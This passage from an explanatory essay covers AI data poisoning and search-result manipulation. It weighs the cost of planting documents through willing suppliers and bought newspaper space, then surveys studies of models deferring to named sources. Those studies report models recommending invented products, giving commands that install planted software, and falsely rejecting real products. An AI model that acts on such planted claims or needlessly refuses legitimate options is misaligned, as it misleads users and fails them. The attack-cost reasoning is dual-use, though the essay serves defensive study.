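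An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages. Trying only pages with comments would cut this to about 6,300 (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). A commenting bot could manage either number, but the real figures could be higher because some sites block bots in ways a stored page doesn't reveal, and AI companies may use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

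### One willing supplier

Anthropic argues that knowing 250 documents are enough doesn't help attackers much, because their main difficulty has been getting text into the training data at all. A supplier who agrees to include the text removes that difficulty, and the low number helps hide the text among the supplier's other documents.

Suppose a company sells an AI developer an archive of a million magazine articles and secretly accepts payment from an attacker to add more documents. If the attacker needed 155,000 documents, they would make up 13% of the archive, and a buyer who read a few dozen articles at random would almost certainly come across one. If the attacker needed 250, they would make up 0.025%, and a buyer who read 1,000 articles at random would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

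A larger training set also doesn't protect the developer if an attacker needs about 420,000 tokens regardless of the set's size, because one supplier can still hide that many. If the attacker instead had to control 0.1% of the data, the required amount would grow with the training set until no single supplier could hide it.

But if the developer filtered the archive and kept only 5.5% of documents, the supplier would have to add about 4,500 articles to get 250 through. The buyer who read 1,000 articles would then have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. Professionally edited articles would probably pass such filters far more often than pages with comments do, so the number the supplier needs should be between 250 and 4,500. The buyer would also have to recognise the planted article, and a paragraph that praises a brand of car is much harder to spot than random tokens.

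The text itself would be cheap. A seller in China in Liu and colleagues' study charged $14 for 13 posts, so 250 posts would cost about $270 at that rate. Most of the price would be what the supplier charged for the risk to its business.

Attackers could also infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, the workers vgel worried about. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility, but note that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of attacks through the public web.

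### What filtering and later training remove

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. When they continued training models with the German-switching backdoor on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. An attacker with either goal may need more than 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues did not estimate how many more.

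Graf and colleagues tested a payload closer to what an advertiser might buy. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that one company was better than its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest model did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size.

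That share of the data is roughly 520,000 tokens, not far from the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Comparing model sizes also suggests that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 percentage points after training on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, which were 0.01% of its data. The largest model shifted by 11.2 points after training on twice as many, which were only 0.001% of its data. But two results aren't enough to establish a rule, and larger models may instead learn such claims more easily.

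Graf and colleagues then removed most of the effect by fine-tuning the models on clean chat and safety examples, which reduced the largest model's shift from 11.2 points to 2.3. Larger models kept less of their shift. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the largest kept 14%. Current commercial models are far larger and go through much more fine-tuning, so they might keep even less, but nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

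An attacker also has to choose between text that filters miss and text that has a lasting effect. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. But when they wrote those claims as plain text, without labels such as "Q" and "A", fine-tuning erased the effect on the largest model. Labelled claims still produced a shift of two or three points after fine-tuning, but a filter can look for the labels.

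Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could extract comments separately or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Neither measure would help against a willing supplier, who can put the payload in the article itself. Anthropic sees a different advantage for developers, because the attacker must commit to a text first and developers can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards.

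A contractor's poisoned fine-tuning examples enter near the end of training, so less clean training follows to weaken their effect. But fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web archives, so a developer can have people read a larger share of them.

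## What makes a trusted institution accept or refuse?

A data supplier risks its future sales if it adds 250 poisoned documents to an archive, and so does a newspaper if it secretly sells space in its news pages. An attacker has to offer enough to cover that risk, so the price of an institution's endorsement depends on how much the institution would lose and how likely the loss is.

Suppose an institution earns a profit of P a year because people trust it, and it values a dollar received next year at d dollars today, with the same discount for each further year. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. The institution's future profits from trust are worth dP + d²P + d³P + … = dP/(1 − d) today. If there is a probability q that the public will discover a secret deal and permanently stop trusting the institution, the expected loss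 from the deal is q × dP/(1 − d). An institution that cares only about money accepts a payment b when b is greater than this loss.

If P is $100,000 and d is 0.9, the future profits are worth $900,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, the institution should accept any offer above $90,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Smallest payment worth taking |
|---|---|
| P = $100,000, d = 0.9, q = 0.1 | $90,000 |
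| Annual profit from trust is $10,000 | $9,000 |
| The chance of discovery is 1% | $9,000 |
| The chance of discovery is 50% | $450,000 |
| The institution values next year at half of this year (d = 0.5) | $10,000 |
| The institution is more patient (d = 0.95) | $190,000 |
| Profit from trust shrinks by a fifth every year | About $25,700 |
| Discovery destroys only a quarter of the profit | $22,500 |

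A newspaper in decline is much cheaper to buy than a stable one with the same profit today, because it has less of a future to protect. An account that exists only to carry advertising has almost no future to protect. Tang and colleagues found that the Chinese network used many of its accounts for only a season or two. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% had published no placement in the last sixty days of the study.

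An attacker who pays every year gets no discount. If each year brings a new 10% chance of discovery, the institution in the first row still needs $90,000 a year. At that rate, staying honest and cheating are each worth $1 million to it, counting this year's profit.

An employee weighs a payment against what they personally could lose. On the same assumptions, an editor whose job pays $40,000 a year more than the next best one would accept any payment above $36,000, however much the magazine stands to lose. A Forbes editor reportedly took $6 million in secret, far more than most employees would risk losing in salary.

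The formula leaves out conscience, which leads some people to refuse any sum. It also assumes the institution knows q, but in practice the institution can only guess.

### What economists add

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004, published in a journal in 2005) models a fuller version of this problem. Sellers arrive one after another, each with a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1. Buyers learn the quality only after buying, so without certification they pay the average, 0.5. A certifier can inspect a product for a fee and announce its true quality, or take a bribe and announce a perfect 1. Buyers who discover one false certificate never believe that certifier again.

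Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. His condition for honesty is the formula above with q set to 1, the profit per seller in place of P, and the largest bribe a bad seller would offer in place of b. When inspection costs nothing and the certifier keeps the whole bribe, honesty requires d to be at least 0.854. That minimum would rise to 0.983 if buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten.

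In this model d measures how much a certifier values the next seller's business relative to the current one's, so busy certifiers have an advantage. If a certifier values next year at 0.9 and sees one seller a year, its d is 0.9, below the required 0.983. If it sees ten sellers a year, its d is about 0.99, which is high enough. The busy certifier is offered no larger a bribe but would lose more business by taking it. Strausz concludes that honest certification favours a single large certifier, and that price competition tends to produce one.

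He also found that a certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest. In the example with free inspection, the most profitable fee is 0.25, but honesty is easiest to sustain at about 0.29. At the higher fee, fewer sellers buy certificates, so uncertified products are better on average and buyers pay more for them. The seller of a worthless product then gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

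Some remedies can backfire for a related reason. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's false accounts, a 2002 US law stopped auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. The law was meant to remove a disguised bribe, but Strausz points out that it also reduced the future income an honest auditor stands to lose by becoming dishonest.

An honest certifier may still reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, yet can still capture much of the gain from trade. On Strausz's scale, if buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, sellers will pay up to 0.5 for a pass from which buyers learn nothing beyond the average quality. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers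 can lead to full disclosure, whereas in Strausz's model it threatens their honesty.

Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* adds that vague certificates make bribery less of a threat, because nobody can buy a perfect score from a certifier that never issues one. Publication in a newspaper is close to a vague pass mark. A reader or an AI system learns that the text met the newspaper's standard, but not by how much it exceeded it. A system that treats publication as a high score therefore gives the buyer more credit than the newspaper certified.

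Credit rating agencies are the best-known test of these ideas. Since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the companies and banks whose debt they rate, so their customers want favourable ratings. The usual defence is that a careless agency would lose its reputation. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, asks whether accuracy is consistent with maximising profit. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in *Rating the Raters* (2009), found that reputation restrains an agency only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. If too much comes from that work, the agency does better by inflating its ratings and accepting the eventual loss of trust.

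The evidence on competition fits Strausz better than Lizzeri. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately.

Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but Standard & Poor's is still one of the two largest rating agencies, even though it agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors and regulators had built its ratings into their rules and had few alternatives. An institution that is hard to replace may lose only a small part of its profit when it is caught, so it may vouch for something for less money than its size suggests.

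### A town with nothing to hide

None of this restrained the town council of Clark, Texas, when it renamed the town Dish in exchange for free television. The deal was public, so discovery was certain, but discovery did the town almost no harm because the deal was lawful and nobody's trust in the town depended on its refusing. The expected loss in the formula was therefore close to zero, and the free television only had to make up for the price of new signs and the residents' attachment to the old name.

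That attachment can be hard to overcome, as the milk board found when it asked Biggs, California, to change its name. The town would certainly have lost its old name by accepting, and neither secrecy nor luck would have reduced that loss.

The formula also counts only what the institution itself would lose. Map readers rely on a town's official name but pay the town nothing for it, so P is close to zero even if millions of people trust the record. P is also close to zero for a government office that publishes free data, though officials who take secret payments risk prison. Free public records are therefore a good first target for an attacker who wants a source that earns very little from the trust others place in it.

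### An institution that does not know what it is carrying

The formula assumes that somebody at the institution weighs an offer. According to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025), the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, in April 2000. Its named authors, the outside scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup, as people used it, "does not pose a health risk to humans". Nobody has shown that Roundup's maker, Monsanto, offered the journal anything.

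In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee proposed saving money on a later paper by having Monsanto staff write it, while the outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

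The journal retracted the review on November 29, 2025, more than 25 years after publishing it and eight years after the emails came out. By then it had been cited 614 times according to the Web of Science database, though its defenders count more than 1,200 citations. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the two scholars whose complaint led to the retraction, placed it in the top 0.1% of cited literature on glyphosate. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), they wrote that health agencies in the United States and New Zealand had kept citing it without caveat after 2017. Wikipedia's articles on Roundup also used it, and senior editors removed notes about its origins. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that many AI models are trained partly on Wikipedia.

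The editors took about a month once Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to them in July 2025, so a long investigation does not explain the delay. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor who retracted the paper, said that theirs was the first complaint to reach him and described the earlier years as "two parallel information streams not connecting". There had been older warnings of some kind, however. According to Terra Daily, a paediatrician who had signed a critical letter in 2002 told AFP that the retraction matched what the signatories had complained about then.

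Not everyone accepts the retraction. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's part did not amount to authorship and that the acknowledgments disclosed it. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call the decision censorship. They argue that the editor found no scientific error, that Williams's college had investigated the ghostwriting charge and found no support for it, and that later reviews of more data reached the same conclusion as the paper. The editor had also complained that the paper relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies and left out others. Borgert and colleagues reply that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors and that the paper had said so.

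These objections carry weight on whether glyphosate is safe, which the retraction did not try to settle, but they do less to rebut the charge about authorship. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), Borgert, who has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, said he would expect Monsanto employees to have given the authors written summaries of the studies, but he disputed that this made it ghostwriting. Some of the later support is also not clearly independent. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim as confirmation, and Greim signed their editorial. In June 2026 the publisher of Greim's review was investigating it and one other paper over similar claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

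Who wrote the review matters to a reader even if every sentence in it is true, because a manufacturer would probably call its product safe whether or not it was. Van den Berg wrote in the retraction notice, quoted by ScienceAlert, that not knowing which parts Monsanto's employees wrote "creates uncertainty about the integrity of the conclusions drawn".

Demanding a higher price could not have protected the journal, because nobody tried to buy its endorsement. It could only have asked who drafted the text, as Borgert says some journals now do. The people who did know had little to fear from a penalty so far away. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss certain to come in 25 years weighs only about 7% as much as the same loss today. Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, both before the penalty came.

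### Laws that require disclosure

Lawmakers have usually responded to hidden payments by requiring disclosure. In the best-known American example, record companies in the 1950s paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice called payola. Congress held hearings and tightened the broadcasting law in 1960. Alan Freed, a disc jockey who had helped popularise rock and roll, lost his job and later paid a $300 fine for commercial bribery.

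The law allows the payment but requires the station to announce that someone paid for the material, and who. Since the 1960 changes, a disc jockey who accepts money to play a record must tell the station, a record supplier or producer who knows of a payment must pass the information on, and the station must make a reasonable effort to find out. Failing to pass the information on can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

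The economist Ronald Coase objected to this approach in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979). Record companies compete for airtime because it sells records. Coase saw payola as the price of that airtime, and expected that suppressing it would push companies into other kinds of promotion that might cost more and work less well. He also noted that much of the pressure against payola came from established music businesses, whose smaller rivals used it to get their songs heard.

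Coase's argument is strongest for products that the audience can judge. A listener who hears a dull song can change the station, whoever paid for it. But someone who reads that a filter removes lead from tap water can't taste whether it does, so they rely on the newspaper's judgement, which the payment has replaced. Coase's prediction about substitutes still applies, because an attacker who can no longer pay in cash can offer consulting work, free data or a finished article.

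Outside broadcasting, the main American rules are the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, which explain how the Commission applies the general ban on deceptive business practices. Endorsers must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that would affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The Commission can hold the advertiser, the endorser and sometimes the advertising agency responsible.

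The Commission came closer to addressing lost labels in 2015, in a guide for businesses on advertisements that look like articles. It told advertisers to keep the disclosure attached when such an advertisement reappears in search results or social media, for example by including the disclosure in the link text. An AI answer that repeats the advertisement is a similar case, though the guide predates chatbots and concerns links rather than summaries.

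China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise advertisements as such and that mass media label them. In 2024 the market regulator published a guide applying this to unlabelled online content that promotes a product. Tang and colleagues note that under this standard, an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate. The publisher can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,500.

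A second Chinese agency, the Cyberspace Administration, began a campaign against the misuse of AI on April 30, 2026, six weeks after the television broadcast about the Apollo 9 wristband. It published bulletins on July 6 and September 2. In the second, it named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Does a machine reader count? |
|---|---|---|---|
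| US broadcasting law | The station, and those who know of a payment further back | Listeners and viewers, during the programme | No, though a transcript would include a spoken notice |
| FTC Endorsement Guides | The endorser and the advertiser | Consumers | No; the test is what people notice |
| China's Advertising Law | The publisher of the advertisement | Consumers | No |
| China's 2026 campaign | Nobody; it acts against the marketing itself | Not applicable | In effect yes, since it treats misleading the AI system as the offence |

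### What disclosure changes

A duty to disclose makes a secret deal riskier, because the institution risks a fine as well as its reputation. For the newspaper in the first example, a 10% chance of the maximum Chinese fine raises the smallest payment it would accept from $90,000 to about $91,450, and nearly all of that still compensates for the risk of losing trust. A disclosure rule probably deters such a newspaper mainly by giving rivals and reporters a clear offence to expose, which makes scandal more likely and more damaging.

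Only the fine can deter a seller with no reputation to lose. Ignoring the cost of the work, the seller who charged $14 to promote a made-up imaging method would profit on average unless the chance of the maximum fine exceeded about one in a thousand. Chinese reporters found even cheaper offers, and one headline that Tang and colleagues cite gave the price of poisoning an AI model as 9.9 yuan, or less than $1.50. The network has not behaved as if it expected to be fined. Since 2025, its accounts have published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services by name.

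Part of the difficulty is that officials have acted against individual articles and vendors. Removing a few articles changes little when one client's campaign runs across many accounts. Tang and colleagues recommend that regulators target the agencies and the pools of accounts they run. They also caution that a company may buy "distribution" without knowing how its agency provides it. Such a company would be in much the same position as the journal that carried the glyphosate review.

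Disclosure rules affect law-abiding institutions differently, and can make a trusted name cheaper to buy when the audience reads only an AI's answer. Suppose a newspaper wants $90,000 to run the lead-filter article without disclosing the payment, but would run the same words as a labelled advertisement for $2,000. It charges less for the advertisement because the label keeps it within the rules and lets readers discount the claim. If an AI assistant then repeats the claim without the label, the manufacturer has paid $2,000 for much of what the secret deal would have given it for $90,000.

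The law also places the duty where it cannot fix this. Qiu and Mei separate two cases that look alike to a user. If an advertiser pays the AI company, they think disclosure is the right response. If an outsider steers the AI through the documents it retrieves, without the company's help, they consider it a security matter. A sponsored article is an advertisement to the newspaper that sold it and outside interference to the AI company, which received no money and may not know of the deal. None of the rules in the table expressly requires the AI company to pass on a label it finds. The American broadcasting law comes closest, since it requires each person in the chain to inform the next, but only as far as the station.

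Human readers also lose track of labels. The glyphosate review thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" and named key employees, but it did not say that they had written any of it. The European Food Safety Authority said that its reviewers had understood the company's role from this acknowledgement, and that ghostwriting would not have changed their assessment. Most papers that later cited the review did not mention its connection with Monsanto.

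## Do AI models believe a claim more because of who vouches for it?

When a sponsored article loses its label before an AI model uses it in an answer, the publisher's name usually remains in the web address. A manufacturer that pays for that name needs the model to believe the text more because of it. Researchers can test for this effect by changing a claim's source while keeping its wording the same.

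In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated each question with a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. On questions a model had first answered correctly, the note made Grok-4.20 switch to that wrong answer 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 44.7%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 0.6%.

The same wrong answer had little effect on Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. It raised Grok's error rate by 0.8 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.1, while the note about a verified source raised them by 79.6 and 34.5 points. Developers train models not to agree with users just to please them, but that training evidently doesn't stop a model from deferring to a source.

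Kumar and Chopra found a possible reason inside three open models. They averaged the difference in each model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) with and without the source's endorsement. Removing that pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the pattern for a user's endorsement cut it by at most 11. Deference to sources and deference to users therefore seem partly separate, and a developer could train one away and leave the other.

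### The same words under another name

A note about a "verified source" doesn't identify an institution, so an attacker could put one on a personal website for free. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables of facts about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to a named, invented source. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models couldn't already know the answer, so the source was the only good reason to prefer one table. They generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

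Stated expertise has a similar effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical problems. The models accepted a wrong answer more often, and became more confident, when the person endorsing it seemed more expert.

A respected name doesn't help every claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), attributing clearly false claims to the World Health Organization made four models slightly more willing to agree with them. But when a claim was stated in absolute terms, a more authoritative source made the models less willing to agree. The filter manufacturer might therefore do better to buy an article saying its product removes most lead than one saying it removes all lead.

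*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached the names of real outlets and journals to equivalent texts. Models' preference for a source depended on the subject and on how the text identified the source. Models chose papers attributed to the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that gave its name, but in 53% of those that gave its handle on X. Telling models to disregard the source mostly failed.

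Those were small or older models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model tended to favour and one from a site it tended to avoid, and then swapped the site names. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it carried the favoured site's name, a hotel 20 points more often and a paper 14 points more often. The effect went in the same direction in all 36 combinations of model and search category, though three of the effects could have been due to chance.

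Models can even choose a worse product when it comes from a site they favour. Song and colleagues looked at cases in which one result met one fewer requirement than another and the model chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time. Choosing a shop's listing differs from believing a newspaper's claim, but in both cases the model uses a name to fill gaps in the evidence. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models that the researchers tested this way.

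Song and colleagues also showed how a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. A model could learn to favour a newspaper in the same way from years of accurate reporting, and it would keep that preference after the newspaper began selling its space.

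### Planted pages in search results

These experiments mostly gave the model a claim and a name. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to search for evidence and weigh it against other pages. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product, service or strategy and had GPT-5.4-mini write pages promoting it.

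A program then gave 13 models real Google results in which planted pages replaced either the top result or the top three. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with planted pages, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the invented option, even if it also advised the user to consult a professional. No model recommended an invented option when the results were clean.

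The researchers grouped the attacks into five modes. The table splits the hidden-text mode in two because they tested both hidden instructions and hidden factual claims.

| What the attacker plants | Average success across 13 models | Highest success for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A hidden factual claim in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A claim in the search preview that the page itself doesn't make | 1.2% | 4.5% |
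| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The attack's overall success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5.4-mini also resisted well, at 0.8%. It wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, including its own, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its verdicts in a sample of the cases where it judged itself.

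The models were much better at ignoring commands than at rejecting false evidence. An attacker who can persuade an institution to print only one sentence would therefore probably do better with a false fact than with an instruction.

The success rate also varied by subject. One forged authority succeeded in 2.1% of finance cases, 7.0% of health cases, 23.8% of law cases and 23.8% of consumer technology cases.

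Chen and colleagues varied the number of pages planted for Gemini-3-Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source's page or moving the planted pages up or down the results had almost no effect. The repetition result seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding, but their models were older and had to choose between two claims with no other evidence. An attacker targeting a model like Gemini-3-Flash would gain more from articles in three publications than from three articles in one.

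Some attacks that failed by this measure still changed the answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. Among failed attacks that used a chain of citations, 15% moved the answer by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer to clean results.

### How much of this was due to authority?

SearchGEO didn't test the same page without its forged credentials, so the 14.2% figure for a forged authority doesn't measure how much the credentials helped. On Gemini-3-Flash, a single page from the set of agreeing sources succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a forged authority. The credentials may have added little, but the pages contained different text, so this comparison doesn't show that credentials are useless.

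A fairer comparison is between the two attacks that used three pages each. On average, pages that cited an authority had a success rate 12.4 points higher than pages that merely agreed, but simple agreement worked slightly better on Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Some of the agreeing pages also looked institutional, so the difference may come from the citations as much as from the authority.

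SearchGEO also leaves out the case that matters most for a paid deal, in which a real institution vouches for the attacker's content. Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers don't control real high-authority sites, such as government and university domains or Wikipedia. The institutions they forged were fictional, so no model could have learned to trust them. A cooperative institution gives the attacker a domain that passes any check and a name that may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

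A purchased article might also mislead models that resisted the forgeries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often detected signs of coordination among planted pages and answered from the remaining results. A single article in a real newspaper would not show those signs. SearchGEO can't show whether Claude would have accepted such an article, and its success rates may understate what an attacker could achieve with a real institution's help. They may also overstate what an attacker could achieve without that help, because the researchers guaranteed every planted page a place in the first set of results.

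### What a defensive prompt changes

Chen and colleagues gave three of the more vulnerable models a longer prompt. It ranked types of evidence in five tiers and instructed the models to check that domains were authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat web content as potentially hostile.

| Model | All attacks, no defence | All attacks, with the prompt | Forged authority, no defence | Forged authority, with the prompt |
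|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 25.0% | 4.5% |

The prompt helped all three models, but it did little to protect Gemini-3-Flash from forged authority. When the forged authority came with citations, Gemini's failure rate rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%.

The software around a model can also make it more vulnerable. The researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly default settings. Forged authority succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 59.1% of the time, more than twice as often as before, but less often against the other two models. The researchers did not determine which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

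Parts of the defensive prompt could backfire if an attacker pays for an article in a newspaper. The newspaper's domain is authentic, and a ranking of evidence would probably put the newspaper above a forum or a company's own website. Only the requirement for independent sources would clearly hinder the attacker, and syndicated copies of the article might satisfy it.

### Rejecting real products

A model that distrusts unfamiliar claims can also reject true ones. Chen and colleagues call this error false rejection and tested for it with questions about OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills. Bad advice about skills is especially dangerous because the answer may include a command that installs the attacker's software.

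With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or its skills were a legitimate option in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 10 properly. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, Claude always rejected it, while GPT-5.4-mini always gave the user the command to install it. Across OpenClaw and two other systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16.

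GPT-5.4-mini's score of 0.8% on the main test therefore overstates how well it judges sources. It usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely on knowledge from training. That would help with questions about password managers, where the training data covers the established brands, but not with questions about newly released software. Gemini-3.1-Pro has a similar weakness, since it almost never changed a correct trivia answer because of a "verified source", yet 21.2% of SearchGEO's attacks on it succeeded.

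Claude's false rejections may be a narrow problem. It made none in 11 checks of another agent system and of ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill only read information, Claude's false rejection rate fell from 80% to zero, though it still failed to give a useful answer in 75% of cases. But if developers respond to attacks by making models more suspicious in general, honest companies with new products will suffer and, like attackers, will have more reason to pay for coverage in a publication that the models already accept.

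### Reports built on user posts

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open agents on 176 questions across 11 topics. The same Reddit threads and other user posts kept appearing in searches for different questions on a topic, so an attacker could reach many users by commenting on one page.

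The researchers simulated such a comment by altering search results before the agent received them, without posting anything online. For each topic, they added about 13 words to the preview of one frequently retrieved page. One addition praised Sol Azteca, a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin, and an agent then called it "highly recommended" in its report.

The altered preview reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product or business. When the agent received the text, 38% to 51% of reports named it. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports mentioned a nonexistent compound the researchers had planted.

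All three systems in the main test ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so current agents may be harder to fool. Exposure also varies widely among commercial products. User posts made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports on 176 questions, but only 0.4% of those in OpenAI's reports on the same questions.

### Why pay when a personal website can work?

Paying an institution to vouch for a claim may seem pointless if 13 words on Reddit or a reporter's joke page about hot dogs can change an AI answer. Broader surveys of what AI search tools cite give this objection some support. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources Google's products returned for 11,500 queries. AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google search to use popular, government or educational sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and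 Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. Most of the domains the tools cited appeared only rarely, and a detection program classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated.

An obscure page can clearly get into an answer. But a page about a water filter, unlike one about a joke ranking or an invented concept, has to compete with other pages on the same subject. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that the source matters when two claims conflict.

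Free methods are also easier to block. When Zhang and colleagues cut off one system from eight sites that host user posts, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the score may not capture what readers value in first-hand accounts. An AI company would lose much more by blocking every newspaper that carries sponsored articles. Moderators can also remove posts. After a draft of the study became public, a forum about medical supplements recognised that it was already a target and changed its moderation.

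An attacker can estimate how many answers a text would influence with and without an institution's name on it. Suppose people ask an assistant n relevant questions a year. The assistant retrieves the attacker's text for a share r of them and repeats its claim in a share s of those cases. If each such answer earns the attacker v dollars, the text is worth n × r × s × v dollars a year. The attacker should pay at most the difference between the text's value with the name and its value without it.

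For example, suppose the filter manufacturer expects 100,000 questions a year and a profit of $5 from each answer that repeats its claim. If the assistant retrieved the company's own page for 10% of the questions and repeated the claim in 20% of those cases, the page would influence 2,000 answers a year. If a newspaper article raised both shares to 30%, it would influence 9,000. The newspaper's name would then add 7,000 answers, worth $35,000 a year. That is far more than the $2,000 that the newspaper in an earlier example charged for a labelled advertisement, but much less than the $90,000 it wanted for a secret deal.

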